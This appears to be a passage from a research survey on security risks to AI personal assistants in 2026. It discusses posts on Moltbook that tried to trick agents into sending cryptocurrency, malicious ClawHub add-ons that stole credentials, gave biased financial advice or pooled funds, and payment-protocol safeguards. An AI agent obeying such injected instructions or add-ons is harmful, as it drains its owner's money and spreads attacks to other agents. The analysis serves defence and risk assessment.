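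Zenity Labs' *Agent-to-Agent Exploitation in the Wild* describes posts meant to trick agents into handing over cryptocurrency. The researchers could not confirm that any attempt succeeded, and some agents recognised the trick and warned others in the comments.

The harmless-link test is the best evidence that posts could change what strangers' agents did. Agents in more than 70 countries followed the link, though opening a link is a much smaller step than sending money. The count doesn't separate agents that found the link in Zenity Labs' own posts from those that found it elsewhere. Zenity Labs also saw other agents publish variations of its posts, and gives three examples. These copies are the closest evidence that a message passed through one agent to the next, but Zenity Labs did not measure how many agents followed the link because of them.

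To see why that number matters, suppose hypothetically that 1% of the agents that followed the link also reposted it, and that each repost led 20 more agents to follow it. The reproduction number would be 0.01 × 20 = 0.2, and the message would soon die out. It would keep spreading only if more than 5% of the agents reposted it.

Agents on Moltbook rarely had extended conversations, which also made long chains unlikely. Li found that almost 94% of comments replied directly to a post rather than to another comment.

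Researchers disagree about how much the agents influenced each other in general. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found that they barely changed in response to one another. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month and found that they responded strongly to social rewards and adopted their communities' norms. Both findings could be right if agents learned which kinds of post won approval but took little from individual conversations. Neither finding establishes that agents passed on harmful instructions. Messages have spread from agent to agent in laboratory tests, but Papadopoulos and colleagues judge the present risk limited.

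### Malicious add-ons

The evidence about malicious add-ons is firmer. *ASTELD* (2026) reports that in early 2026 anyone with a week-old GitHub account could publish an add-on on ClawHub. In early February the security company Koi (2026) audited all 2,857 add-ons then available and found that 341, or about 12%, were malicious. It linked 335 of them to a single campaign. By 16 February it had found 824 malicious add-ons among more than 10,700, or less than 8%.

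Most of these add-ons were disguised as useful tools, such as cryptocurrency trackers or video summarisers, and called for installing another program that stole passwords and wallets. One fake weather tool copied the agent's keys.

*ASTELD* and the survey *SoK* (2026) both cite a later total of 1,184 from other reports. Koi's counts are better evidence because the company did the audit itself. But they don't measure harm to users, since Koi doesn't report how many people installed the add-ons.

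ClawHub responded by scanning add-ons for malware, but Unit 42 found five malicious ones still available between February and May. OpenClaw has since deleted them. One gave financial advice that favoured products that earned its publisher a commission, and the publisher could change the recommendations after installation. Another got agents to pool cryptocurrency in its publisher's wallet to drive up the price of a new token. These agents acted together because they all followed the same add-on, not because they persuaded each other.

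Scanning add-ons is difficult partly because they can do harm through ordinary written instructions, without any malicious code. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) cites an analysis in which three scanners checked 67,453 submissions. Of the add-ons that at least one scanner called malicious, over 80% were flagged by only one scanner, and just 0.69% by all three. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) explains that the scanners look for different things. For example, one often flags add-ons that could do a lot of damage, whether or not anyone has abused them. The number of flagged add-ons is therefore a poor estimate of the number that are malicious.

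These were supply-chain attacks, but none of these sources describes an add-on that used a victim's account to publish another, which is how the npm worms grew. Disconnecting the first agent that installed a bad add-on would not have protected the next one, because both got it from ClawHub.

### Agents that shop and pay

An assistant that can pay gives an attacker a more direct way to profit, so companies have designed checks on what it may buy. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, as announced in September 2025, requires a signed record of what the buyer approved. The buyer signs for the exact basket and price if present, or otherwise signs limits in advance, such as a maximum price, and the agent may buy within them. OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol, released the same month, uses a payment token that works only for a particular seller and up to a set amount.

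Mastercard's Agent Pay has been live in Australia since January 2026, according to Reid and colleagues. Customers of two large banks can authorise an agent to buy things for them, and the shop, the shop's bank and the card issuer can each see that an agent made the purchase. Visa and Stripe launched similar services at about the same time.

These checks can limit how much a compromised agent spends. They help less when false information leads an agent to a dishonest seller, because the purchase may be within the limits its owner set. Reid and colleagues warn that one party could run many agents that vouch for one another. Moltbook owners have an average of 88 agents each, which suggests that a seller could easily create many agents to pose as satisfied customers. The card companies' checks also don't protect an assistant that controls a cryptocurrency wallet directly.

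Real traffic is hard to judge, because a launch shows that agents can pay but not how often they do. Reid and colleagues describe deployments of this kind as small in scale in mid-2026. Online commerce was also a small part of Anthropic's sample of tool calls, and included work for shops as well as shoppers.

Large numbers of shopping agents could cause trouble even if none were compromised. Reid and colleagues imagine a market, such as energy, in which one supplier cuts its price slightly and many agents switch to it at once. If that supplier then raises its price to cope with the demand, all the agents leave for the next cheapest, and the cycle repeats. This feedback resembles the feedback between trading agents.

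Spreading out the agents' decisions would help. If 300,000 agents all check prices on the same night, a supplier could gain or lose most of them by morning. If each checks on a random day of a 30-day month, only about 10,000 would switch on the first day. Reid and colleagues suggest compulsory delays and automatic pauses when too many agents switch at once. The scenario is still hypothetical, and contracts or switching fees would slow many real customers.

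### Is this the most open route for spread?

In theory, personal assistants are the most exposed of the six sectors. They read text from strangers, have access to much of their owners' accounts and data, and often run without supervision. Many also share the same software and add-ons. If a malicious message started to spread, no company could isolate every infected agent.

Most of the confirmed failures in early 2026 came from central services. ClawHub distributed malicious add-ons, and Moltbook left credentials exposed. Attackers had little reason to develop a message that agents would pass along when they could publish an add-on and wait for people to install it. Thousands of malicious posts on Moltbook led to no documented outbreak, which suggests that the reproduction number there was below 1.

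But that evidence has a large gap, because nobody followed the agents after they read the posts. A company with a security team may investigate a compromised agent and publish what it finds, but the owner of a home assistant may never notice the problem. Moltbook was also unusually easy to study because its posts were public. Personal assistants can also reach each other through private email and shared documents, where outsiders would find an outbreak much harder to see.

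Owners can reduce the risk without waiting for better data. Someone who wants an agent to read public forums can run it separately, with no access to email or money. A prompt injection in a post could still mislead that agent, but the attacker would have far less to steal and fewer ways to reach other people's agents.
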